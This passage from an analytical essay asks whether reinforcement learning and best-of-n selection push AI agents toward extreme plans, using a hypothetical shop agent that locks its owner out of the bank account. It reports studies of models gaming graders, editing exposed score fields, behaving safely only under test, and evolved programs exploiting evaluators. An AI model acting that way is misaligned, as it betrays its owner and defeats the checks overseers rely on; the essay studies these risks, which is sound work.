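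This finding is less reassuring than it may look. The base model solved a tenth of the problems on one attempt but two thirds within 256 attempts, so it could already solve many problems that it usually failed, and 450 training steps made many of those successes common. Training could likewise turn tactics that a model has learned from human text, such as fake reviews and hidden fees, into its usual plan.

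Later work also disputes the finding itself. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compared nine public trained models with their base models, including four from a collection that Yue and colleagues had used. The base model clearly overtook the trained one in only one comparison, by a narrow margin, and no crossover survived a correction for the number of comparisons. Limits on answer length can also create or hide the effect, because base models tend to write longer answers and so have more of them cut off. These results weaken the claim that training shrinks a model's range, but they don't show that training extends it.

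Sun and colleagues offer more direct evidence of new abilities. They wrote puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about building factories that sort robots by their colored tape, and invented a programming language for the solutions so that no pretraining text could contain them. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve the model, as expected when every attempt earns the same reward.

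They then trained the model in two stages. The first gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed, and the second rewarded only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the rate jumped, and the model eventually solved essentially the whole family. On a harder family, partial credit rose a little, but the full pass rate stayed at zero.

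The 128 failed attempts don't prove that the base model lacked the strategy. With 12,800 attempts in all, a solution with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt would fail to appear 28% of the time. The experiment does show that rewarding intermediate steps can lead a policy to a strategy that a pass-or-fail reward would never reach.

In the shop's case, profit gives partial credit, since a hidden fee of 50 cents earns a little and a fee of 2 euros earns more. A policy could therefore move toward the 19,000-euro plan through small changes, each of which it was fairly likely to try. Limited exploration is a much better safeguard when the policy gets no reward until the extreme plan is complete.

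Other designs also outperform the base model. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Restricting updates to the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's. *KARL* (2026) reports that after three rounds of training, an agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in sixteen.

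Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. But each of their three rounds included a teacher model's worked solutions to about 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what the policy could solve. The policy probably learned the new strategies by imitation, and reinforcement learning then made them reliable. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, found that a model can produce such examples itself. It solves the parts of a harder problem, combines the answers and trains briefly on the result, which helps reinforcement learning get started on problems the model rarely solves directly.

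These experiments suggest that plain pass-or-fail training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, while partial credit, worked examples and careful choice of problems can extend them. The limit on exploration therefore seems to come more from particular training recipes than from reinforcement learning itself, and developers are unlikely to give up methods that make their models more capable.

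### Reaching a strategy without trying it

A policy can also acquire a strategy it never used during training by learning the parts separately. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new lines of reasoning by combining subtasks the model can already solve. Suppose an extreme plan has five steps and the policy takes each one with a probability of 10%, which gives the whole plan a probability of 1 in 100,000. If training on unrelated tasks raises the probability of each step to 60%, the plan's probability rises to about 1 in 13, even though training never rewarded the whole plan.

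How well policies combine skills varies a lot between tasks. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of a bouncing ball with one complication at a time, such as a moving box or gravity. On unseen combinations, it succeeded 60–70% of the time, up from almost never before training. Park, Kaur and Arora studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025). Their models learned to handle more numbers and new solution structures.

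In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that required both, and accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of solution. Sun and colleagues also saw almost no success on simulations with qualitatively new behavior. They suggest that results were better with code because a programmer can merge two modules without inventing a new idea.

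Running a shop seems closer to the coding case. Writing reviews, editing a checkout page and filing a complaint are separate jobs, and an agent that can do each one needs no new idea to do all three. So the evidence gives some reason to doubt that training will produce entirely novel schemes, but much less reason to doubt that a policy could assemble the 19,000-euro plan.

A model that reasons before it acts can also explore plans without carrying them out. Suppose the shop's agent thinks of 50 plans before each attempt, each with the same 1-in-100,000 chance of being the rare one. Over 10,000 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of thinking of the rare plan, compared with 9.5% if it considered only the plan it carried out. It may not act on the rare plan, but its ideas aren't random either. An agent that reasons about what the score counts will look directly at the places where the score is wrong.

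The causes of extreme strategies in real training can be hard to identify. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from the developers of an agent at Alibaba, describes unrequested actions during their training work, including cryptocurrency mining on the company's hardware, and attributes them to reinforcement learning. Commenters on *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons* questioned whether reinforcement learning was the cause and whether the model in training was responsible. They quoted a later explanation that a model doing a security audit had simulated a miner.

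Better evidence on how policies find and spread exploits comes from a controlled study at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed language models in four training environments, each with a loophole that nobody told them to use. A model could gain reward by:

- behaving safely only in situations that looked like a test;
- copying text to raise its score on an automatic measure of quality;
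- changing a score field that the environment had left exposed;
- claiming more confidence in its answers than they deserved.

The models often learned to exploit the loopholes, sometimes while their scores on the intended task stayed the same or improved. In those cases, a developer who watched only the scores would have had no reason to stop training. The exploits carried over to other settings in limited ways, which gives the moderation objection some support. The researchers also built the loopholes into the environments on purpose, so the study shows that policies find exploits that are easy to reach but provides little evidence about very rare ones.

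Student models could also pick up an exploit by learning from the outputs of a teacher that used it, although in several cases the exploit lasted longer in models that had learned it through reinforcement learning. Because students don't have to discover a strategy themselves, it can become common after a single model finds it. One run of 10,000 attempts has a 9.5% chance of finding the 1-in-100,000 strategy, but the chance that at least one of 20 such runs finds it is about 86%.

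## Learning from imitation and learning from reward

Imitation can spread an exploit from one model to another. But language models begin by imitating human writing, and most people who write about running a shop don't lock out its owner. The fourth premise of the moderation objection relies on this fact. How much protection it gives depends on how differently imitation and reward shape a policy, and on which has more influence over the finished system.

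### What each objective converges to

During pretraining, developers adjust a policy π to minimize its average prediction error on human text. The error on one piece of text is

−log π(y | x)

where x is the text so far, y is what the person wrote next, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gave to y. The error is zero if the model was certain of y, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Averaged over many writers, it is lowest when π(y | x) equals the share of people who would continue x with y. A perfect imitator therefore reproduces the whole spread of human behavior, including its rare parts.

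In outcome-based reinforcement learning, developers adjust the policy to maximize its expected reward,

Σ π(y | x) × R(y)

where R(y) is the reward for y and the sum covers every possible y. Moving probability from a lower-scoring option to a higher-scoring one always raises this sum, so the best policy puts all its probability on whatever scores highest.

Of the 1,000 shopkeepers in the earlier example, 99 choose plan A, one chooses plan B and locks the owner out, and 900 choose weaker plans that succeed half the time. The reward is the probability of reaching 11,000 euros, and the prediction error uses natural logarithms.

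| Policy | Weaker plans | Plan A | Plan B | Prediction error | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the shopkeepers | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Nearly always plan A | 0.9% | 99% | 0.1% | 4.25 | 0.97 |
| Always plan B | 0% | 0% | 100% | unlimited | 0.999 |

The owner would presumably want the second policy, but it isn't optimal under either objective. Perfect reward maximization locks the owner out every time, while perfect imitation does so one time in 1,000. Perfect imitation also misses the target almost half the time, which gives developers a commercial reason to add training with reward.

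Real training doesn't reach either limit. Developers stop early, and when they also penalize drift from the pretrained version, the policy moves toward the softer choice rule of Ortega and colleagues. The distribution that an imitator reproduces also depends on the text so far, x. If x describes an unscrupulous shopkeeper, plan B becomes a more likely continuation.

### Training that ignores consequences

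The two objectives also differ in how they treat later consequences. *Power seeking agents will likely be developed*, a May 2026 LessWrong post, calls a pretrained model "consequence-blind" because pretraining never gives it credit for how its output affects what comes later.

Training a model to predict existing text doesn't push it to make later text easier to predict. Suppose the text is a shopkeeper's diary. If the model could steer the diary toward the shop's closure, every later page could read "closed again today", and its predictions would be nearly perfect. But when the model predicts Tuesday's entry in training, Monday's entry is whatever the shopkeeper really wrote. The update has to treat that entry as a constant, because nobody knows what the shopkeeper would have written on Tuesday if Monday's entry had been different.

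In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect the situations it faces later. If a shop's agent obtains the bank login on Monday and this raises Friday's profit, Friday's reward reinforces Monday's action. This matters because many different goals give an agent a reason to pursue the same means, such as money, access and staying switched on, a tendency called instrumental convergence. Pretraining gives a model no such reason of its own, although the model can still imitate a power-seeker when the text calls for one.

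According to the post, consequence-blindness decreases when reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of computation, when tasks are longer, and when tasks require more general problem-solving. Length matters because an agent that works on very short tasks learns to judge each action mostly on its own merits, as an agent trained with MONA does. The need for general problem-solving determines how far the habit of looking ahead spreads to other tasks.

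According to the post, early signs will probably look harmless, such as an agent that avoids distractions or starts a job by logging in to the server it needs. These would be weak evidence, since a pure imitator would also log in first, as human system administrators do. Human writing is full of people planning ahead. For example, a shopkeeper orders Christmas stock in September, and a model that predicts shopkeepers has to reproduce this. So consequence-blind training can produce a policy that plans ahead about as well as the people it copies, but it doesn't favor plans that work better than theirs.

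For the reasons Turner gave, the post also needs more support for its claim that training on outcomes produces an agent that pursues them. If the shop's agent learned to fetch logins early because this usually led to reward, it might do so out of habit even when it didn't need them.

### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes gives the most ambitious argument that the mildness of imitation will not last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, which he published in February 2026, "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, and a ruthless system is one that lies, cheats or harms people whenever this serves its goals. His argument runs:

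1. Random actions almost never accomplish anything impressive, such as building a company over several years. If an AI does so, something must explain how it finds the right actions.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI searches for actions that bring about outcomes it wants, or it imitates skilled people.
3. Outcome-seeking systems are ruthless by default, whereas imitators take on the mildness of the people they copy.
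4. Today's language models owe their abilities almost entirely to imitation, so they are mostly mild.
5. A superintelligence would have to go far beyond anything people have written, which imitation can't do.
6. So a superintelligence will get its abilities from outcome-seeking and will be ruthless, unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

Byrnes expects this superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI, but he thinks the conclusion also holds if someone modifies language models enough to get there. To support the third premise, he cites researchers' experience with reinforcement learning before language models became dominant. A well-known program that played Tetris, for example, paused the game forever to avoid losing. He also argues that optimization turns modest goals into extreme ones. A goal like "it's good if the human is happy" becomes maximizing the probability that the human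 is happy, which could mean drugging the person by force. The bounded-utility maximizer likewise maximizes the probability of meeting a modest profit target.

Several commenters questioned whether the second premise lists every possibility. One suggested programs that call language models for parts of a larger job, or models that reason at length and then train on their own best work. Byrnes doubts that either would get very far beyond human knowledge. He expects a model trained on its own work to learn from its mistakes as if they were correct, and then to build on them. The two explanations also aren't exclusive, because current agents combine imitation with selection by results. The important question is how that combination behaves.

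### How much comes from imitation

Byrnes supports the fourth premise with an example in *Foom & Doom 2* that he calls somewhat made-up. Suppose a model has to write a difficult mathematical proof. A network with random weights would succeed with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on human preferences raises it to 1%, and outcome-based training raises it to 30%. If one bit is a doubling of the probability, pretraining contributes about 156 bits, human preferences 3 and outcome-based training 5. Pretraining, the imitation stage, therefore supplies 95% of the bits, slightly less than the 99% that Byrnes claims.

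One commenter objected that reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of language-model training, so evidence from older models may soon be out of date. Developers are scaling it up, but Byrnes replies that the ratio of reinforcement-learning compute to pretraining compute is a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning influences the model. Reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to generate attempts. A 10,000-token attempt with a pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit of feedback, while 10,000 tokens of human text give the model a correct answer at every position. With equal computation, reinforcement learning would therefore change the network's weights much less than pretraining.

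The compute ratio can therefore rise quickly while the balance of influence changes slowly. Even an accurate published ratio would not show how much of a model's character came from pretraining. An auditor would need to know the number and size of the updates in each stage.

In an interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Byrnes estimated that outcome-based training contributes about ten bits. The estimate rests on the disputed finding that base models can match trained ones if they get about a thousand attempts.

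Even if the estimate is right, it is less reassuring than it seems. Ten bits is a factor of about 1,000, and one shopkeeper in 1,000 chooses plan B, so ten bits of selection would be enough to make the rarest plan in the example the usual one. Nearly everything a random network writes is gibberish, so most of pretraining's bits go toward producing sensible text and do little to decide between sensible plans. Byrnes himself describes later training as favoring some pretrained patterns of behavior over others, and the outcome for the shop depends on which pattern it favors.

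Byrnes also described results that would leave him confused about his own view. He would definitely be confused by a mild model that a company trained with reward alone, starting from random weights. He would probably be confused by one whose written reasoning was no longer recognizable as any language, and he might be confused by one that solved problems the base model had only a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of solving. These tests are useful because they concern how much reinforcement learning changed the model, regardless of what the training cost.

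### Whether predicting people means being like them

Even a purely pretrained model might not be humanlike inside. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. The internet probably contains a list of products of two large prime numbers, each followed by its factors. A person can write such a line easily by choosing the primes first, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor the product to predict what follows. Making up a nonsense word is also easy, but predicting it would require detailed knowledge of the person's mind.

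Pretraining therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. Yudkowsky adds that a system that learned this harder task would be unlikely to think as people do. He compares it to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. If he is right, a model could write mild text without being mild.

Commenters accepted that the prediction task can require more than human ability, but several said this doesn't show what kind of system the training produces. One compared this to Turner's point that a policy trained with reward need not pursue reward. Yudkowsky endorsed a narrow reading of his claim about difficulty, namely that perfect prediction would take more than human ability.

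Byrnes disputes the comparison with the actress. A person can expect something and then decide separately how to act on that expectation, depending on what they want. Pretraining involves no such decision, because observing that the next letter is "a" directly trains the model to output "a" in that context. Byrnes therefore sees no reason to suppose that the model has other plans behind the character it plays.

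This seems a good answer to the worry about hidden motives, at least for a model that has only been pretrained. It doesn't address Yudkowsky's point that imitation might not limit a model to strategies people could think of. Byrnes also concedes that models sometimes generalize in ways that people wouldn't. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats, for example, and some odd prompts can get models to ignore their training. In the shop, the formula for prediction error guarantees ordinary behavior only in situations like those in the training text. A text that puts the model in charge of a bank login and forty automated advertising accounts may not closely resemble any of them.

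### Whether imitation can copy invention

The fifth premise, that imitation can't go far beyond human knowledge, drew the most objections in the discussion. One commenter argued that because people invented writing without a text to copy it from, a perfect imitator of people would invent things too, and a model that couldn't would be a bad imitator.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years sealed in a box with a virtual world. People produced new sciences and industries after 30,000 BC, but he thinks language models as they exist today could not do the same in the box. A model can imitate Joe both before he studies a branch of mathematics and a month later, since both kinds of text exist. Byrnes doubts that the model learns enough about how Joe progressed to make similar progress in a field nobody has invented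 yet.

The commenter suggested that good notes might be enough. Byrnes replied by imagining a series of able adults who have never seen linear algebra, each of whom gets one hour to help invent it before passing notes to the next. Learning the concepts that others have already found takes more than an hour, so nobody gets as far as adding new ones. He thinks the models in the box would likewise have to keep updating their weights, because no amount of text in their context could replace familiarity with the concepts.

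The models need a rule for deciding which changes to keep. Byrnes expects their errors to compound if they keep whatever seems right to them. If they instead keep what works, they are selecting changes by outcome, and the influence of pretraining shrinks toward zero over the centuries.

Another commenter disputed this last step, arguing that developers could keep training the model's character throughout, and that the model could use its existing values to decide what to learn, as people do. Suppose pretraining counts as one unit of training and each later century adds another. After 99 centuries, pretraining accounts for 1% of the total. But if a fifth of each later unit went to character training, character training would stay at about 20% of the total. Byrnes's dilution argument depends on the later updates including no such training. The commenter put the chance of ending up with nice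 AIs at over 50%, but was less confident about superintelligence.

This calculation covers only quantities of training, and the share needed to preserve a character is unknown. The dispute also concerns systems that establish new sciences without human input. Running a kitchenware shop doesn't require that ability, so the fifth premise gives no reason to expect ruthlessness from the shop's agent. Byrnes largely agrees about current models, which he considers basically safe with respect to human extinction.

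### Whether outcome-seeking has to be ruthless

People are the obvious counterexample to the third premise. Byrnes believes that human brains learn from reward and plan for outcomes, yet most people care about others even when nobody is watching. He attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system, and he studies how they work so that developers could build something similar. He says a solution probably exists, but he worries that raising a kind person might take a human body, community and pace of life, which would be hard to give to an AI.

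One commenter argued that goodwill can evolve without special instincts. People benefit from trustworthy allies, so evolution favored those who could convince others of their goodwill, and the easiest way to do that is often to mean well. Developers could apply the same pressure more effectively, because they can observe everything an AI does, test it in invented situations and examine its internal workings. An agent that looks for chances to cheat may also receive less reward than an honest one if such chances are rare and the penalties are severe.

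Byrnes replied that a sufficiently capable ruthless agent can copy any honest strategy that earns high reward. If leaving the owner's password alone earns more reward whenever the owner might check, the ruthless agent leaves it alone too. The honest agent can therefore never earn more reward than the ruthless one, and it earns less wherever the checks have gaps.

The reply shows how much reward a ruthless agent could earn, but not that training would produce one. If a ruthless policy and an honest one earn the same reward, the score difference that drives each update is zero, so training does not replace whichever came first. After pretraining on human text, that is likely to be the honest policy. Gaps in the checks let the ruthless policy score higher, so updates then favor it. The quality of the checks therefore matters more here than the choice between imitation and reward, and long, open-ended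 tasks are the hardest to check.

An agent can also care only partly about outcomes. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that even a superintelligence could have preferences about how it acts as well as about results. For example, someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend applies their full intelligence to it and doesn't look for loopholes. This weakens his third premise, which then depends on the words "by default". He attributes the default to the kind of reward developers normally use, which depends only on behavior and its results and so is the same for a good friend and a good imitation of one.

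### Whether a pretrained character survives

The optimists' strongest argument combines several of these points. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its version the persona selection model. In this account, pretraining teaches a language model to play many characters, based on the real and fictional people in its training text, and the assistant that users talk to is one of them. Later training modifies this existing character. If the character is decent, it should become more competent and pursue its tasks as a decent, competent person would.

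*Power seeking agents will likely be developed* gives three reasons to expect this character to last for a while, although it predicts that developers will eventually train models long enough that it won't. Pretraining seems to teach more strongly than reinforcement learning, and it shapes the weights first. A helpful character also rarely lowers a model's score, so reinforcement learning rarely selects against it. For example, not wanting to hurt anyone doesn't make a model worse at mathematics.

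Some evidence suggests that human traits persist through later training. Anthropic reports that its assistants often appear to express frustration when they struggle with a task, although nobody explicitly trained them to. It also reports that they resemble people in how they generalize and how they represent their own behavior internally. However, frustration is not evidence of restraint, since frustrated people sometimes cheat.

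Shapira described a more relevant observation from using Anthropic's coding agent. It worked through long jobs, reported back and waited for the next instruction, which made him slightly less pessimistic. The moderation objection predicts that an agent will stop when the job is done. However, this is one user's experience, and the developers also trained the agent to follow instructions, so its stopping may show obedience more than contentment.

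On the other side, Byrnes cites reports from heavy users that the newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than the previous generation. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted to training environments with bugs that let models succeed by cheating. In his account, pretraining produces a lot of behavior that is consistently nice and a little that is nice only until a better opportunity comes along. Training on human preferences doesn't distinguish between the two, so it strengthens both equally. Outcome-based training favors the opportunistic behavior because it sometimes gets results that consistently nice behavior rules out.

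He also told Shapira that developers have since learned to limit the damage, which suggests that its extent depends on how carefully they build the training tasks. The strongest experimental evidence against a durable character still comes from Højmark and colleagues, whose model kept or broke a promise depending on what it predicted the grader would reward. But that model had received no safety training, so the experiment can't show whether continued character training would have preserved its honesty.

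If later training selects among characters, as in the persona selection model, then rewarding fake reviews selects for a character who would post them, along with the other things such a character tends to do. A few faulty training tasks could then do more harm than their share of the training would suggest.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* objects that human text contains no example of a benevolent superintelligence. A model that became superintelligent would have to extrapolate its character, and the result might differ from what people would choose on reflection. A commenter replied that people who chose how to enhance their own minds would have no example to follow either. This reply shows that the two cases share a problem, but it doesn't show that either is safe.

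The shop's agent has plenty of examples to imitate, because people have written a great deal about honest and competent shopkeepers. Some of those shopkeepers closed at five and were satisfied with a decent living. Others never broke a rule but spent forty years trying to sell more pans each year, and an agent with their character would not stop at 11,000 euros.

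## Choosing the best of many attempts at run time

Suppose training has left the shop's agent with the habits of ordinary shopkeepers, so that it proposes plan B, which locks the owner out, about once in 1,000 attempts. The company that sells the agent can still run it 1,000 times on the same request, score each proposal by its probability of reaching 11,000 euros, and carry out only the one with the highest score. The policy is as moderate as before, but the program around it picks the highest score however small the margin. The policy and program together behave like the weak maximizer described earlier, which takes the best option it has thought of. The company can make this maximizer stronger by running more attempts.

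### What selection does to the odds

Researchers call this procedure best-of-n selection. If the scorer rates each plan by its true probability of success, the procedure selects plan B whenever it appears among the n attempts, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Attempts (n) | Weaker plans | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 18.5% | 79.9% | 1.6% |
| 100 | about 0% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
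| 1,000 | about 0% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | about 0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Sixteen attempts raise the overall chance of success from 55% to 88%, and a hundred raise it to 97%. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts adds less than two points and makes a lockout almost seven times as likely.

Selection multiplies the probability of any plan by at most n, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The KL divergence from the base policy also has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the policy's attempts that score lower than a given one. For a single attempt, u is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, while for the winner of n attempts it has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the winner's average of the logarithm of that density. Since log u averages −1/n for the winner, this comes to

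log n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. That is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

The formula assumes that no two attempts tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula can overstate the true divergence by an arbitrarily large amount. With two equally likely answers, for example, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many attempts the program draws.

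### When the score contains errors

A real scorer makes mistakes, and choosing the attempt with the highest score favors attempts that were scored too high. Suppose an attempt's score is its true value plus an error, and that the two are independent and each follow the standard normal distribution. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest-scoring of 16 attempts has an average score of 2.5 but an average true value of only 1.25, because half of the score is error on average. The highest-scoring of 1,000 has an average score of 4.6 and an average true value of 2.3.

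The winner always seems better than it is, but in this example more attempts still help. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution, the winner at large n is usually the attempt with the largest error, and the gain in true value can vanish.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large reward model played the part of the humans. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, selected answers with the small models, and checked the winners against the large one. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted these curves for the true reward:

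- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and the method (this β is unrelated to the one in the softer choice rule). Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. If true reward peaked at n = 16, it would return to its starting level at about n = 4,200.

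The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, which makes the fit more convincing than most. They attribute α partly to ordinary noise, as in the example above, and the fall mainly to answers unlike anything the reward model saw in training. Larger reward models and more training data reduced overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy did not overoptimize more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

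Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same gain. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. They note that their models were too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately, so stronger models might not follow the curves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that other researchers have since found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimization, which trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

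### Reward hacking at inference time

Researchers now call this problem inference-time reward hacking, where "inference" means running a trained model. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They prove that under best-of-n and several related methods, true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. So if it rises at first and then falls, there is a single best n.

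Accuracy can fall steeply as the number of attempts grows. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used a reward model to pick one. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

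Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unlike the model's typical answers. On the mathematics problems, this gave 81.1% accuracy at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, the best method was to ignore the reward model and pick the most typical answer, which kept accuracy at 22.1%. That result favors the moderation objection's intuition that ordinary behavior is safer, at least where the reward model judges answers poorly.

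Khalaf and colleagues hedge differently, with soft best-of-n. It picks among the n attempts at random, with probabilities that rise with the score, so it approximates the β rule for limited deliberation. In one test, the scorer was wrong only about the top 5% of answers. From about n = 50 upward, a well-tuned soft rule earned roughly 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n. That threshold makes sense because 50 answers have a 92% chance of including at least one from that top 5%. In the shop, a soft rule with strength 10 and n = 1,000 would behave much as the β rule did at β = 10, choosing plan B about 1% of the time instead of 63%.

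Tuning such a rule requires a sample of answers whose true value is known from a source other than the score. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports that, for three models, the score kept rising with n while accuracy peaked and then fell. The stopping program of Kalayci and colleagues quits when another answer is no longer worth the computation. Because it measures the gain by the score, it protects against wasted computation but not against this fall in accuracy.

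Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that when a pass-or-fail check accepts some wrong answers, accuracy has a cap that no amount of resampling can exceed, and the best number of attempts is often below 10. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the cap. Suppose 20% of attempts are right, and the check passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 18% of attempts are right and pass, 8% are wrong and pass, and a program that picks any passing answer can't be right more than 18/26, or 69%, of the time. Extra judges may not help much, because they make many of the same mistakes. On one mathematics benchmark, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight language-model judges.

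Iyengar uses a small sample of labeled tasks to choose how many attempts to draw, from which models, and how strictly to check them. The method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tested lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that, with a well-chosen n and under mild conditions, best-of-n is an optimal way to raise the win rate, which is how often the selected answer beats one from the original model. This helps explain why the method works so well in practice. But the win rate counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one, so an agent running a shop could win 99 of 100 comparisons and bankrupt the owner in the one it loses.

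### Searches that build on their own winners

In plain best-of-n, each attempt starts from scratch. Tree search scores partial attempts and continues from the promising ones. Evolutionary search keeps a population of finished attempts, has the model modify the high-scoring ones, and repeats.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary system at Meta that competes in past data-science contests. The system picks a parent with probability proportional to the fifth power of the candidate's rank, counted from the bottom, so in a population of ten it chooses the leader 45% of the time. After 72 hours, it reached the 76th percentile of the contest leaderboards on average, compared with the 65th for a version that ran independent attempts and kept the best.

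The gain depended on the scoring. When agents reported their own scores, the average did not improve with two more days of search (56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72). With a fixed test set that the agents couldn't see, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0. Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame lucky data splits and faulty evaluation code more than memorization of the test data, though they expect that true overfitting could become a problem with more computation.

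Evolutionary search also spreads exploits. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide what a language model should keep in its cache when memory is short. Two evolved programs kept everything, because the evaluator never checked how many items they returned. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user of AlphaEvolve, Google's evolutionary coding system, reports that the system created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length." Once such a program has the highest score in the population, its descendants can take over the search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) proposes having a second agent read every high-scoring program and bar any that exploit the evaluator from becoming parents.

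A single agent can also run this kind of search by trying something, checking the score and trying again, in which case the policy helps to choose n. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) gave coding agents an error score to reduce and held back some data. Three Claude runs stopped after 7 to 12 experiments, while a Codex run made 20. The Codex run cut its error on the visible data to 0.0075, compared with 0.044 for the best Claude run. On the held-back data, it did slightly worse than that Claude run (0.087 against 0.080) and better than the other two. The extra search mostly improved the score on the visible data and did little harm on the held-back data.

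Linked searches don't always justify the extra computation. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search with far less generated text. But Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, report that a team of agents sharing notes solved as many novel puzzles as a group of independent agents four times its size. A team could also reliably solve one task that no single agent could. They add that independent agents may do better when computation is limited or progress is hard to measure.

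### Whether the winner is still a human-like plan

Selection is reassuring mainly because it can choose only among the attempts the policy makes. If the attempts are human-like, so is the winner. A scheme that the policy would propose once in 10²⁰ attempts still has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁷ of being selected with n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as searching very locally around the initial policy. This seems right for a single round of selection, and it rules out truly alien plans at any practical n, but it doesn't rule out plan B, which a real shopkeeper in the example would choose.

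The reassurance weakens when a program selects at every step. Suppose a scheme has 20 steps and the policy would take each with a probability of 10%, so the whole scheme has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If a program draws 16 candidates at each step, the right one is among them 81% of the time. If the score also favors the right one every time, the program completes the scheme about once in 60 runs, with 320 candidate steps per run. The condition about the score matters because the program would drop a scheme at the start if its early steps looked useless.

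Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on a robot policy in simulation in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. The policy proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and scores from a deliberately flawed simulator were used to choose among them. An episode could include 40 such choices. By the KL formula, these could move the policy up to 133 nats from its starting point. A single selection would need roughly 10⁵⁸ attempts to move it that far.

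Across 60 tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised average safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and slightly reduced safety violations. But some groups of tasks got worse. In one group, which involved simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Allowing only movements predicted to be safe didn't solve the problem, because larger draws contained more dangerous movements that the scorer wrongly rated as safe. Softer selection recovered four or five percentage points of safe completion when the flaw was in the simulated physics.

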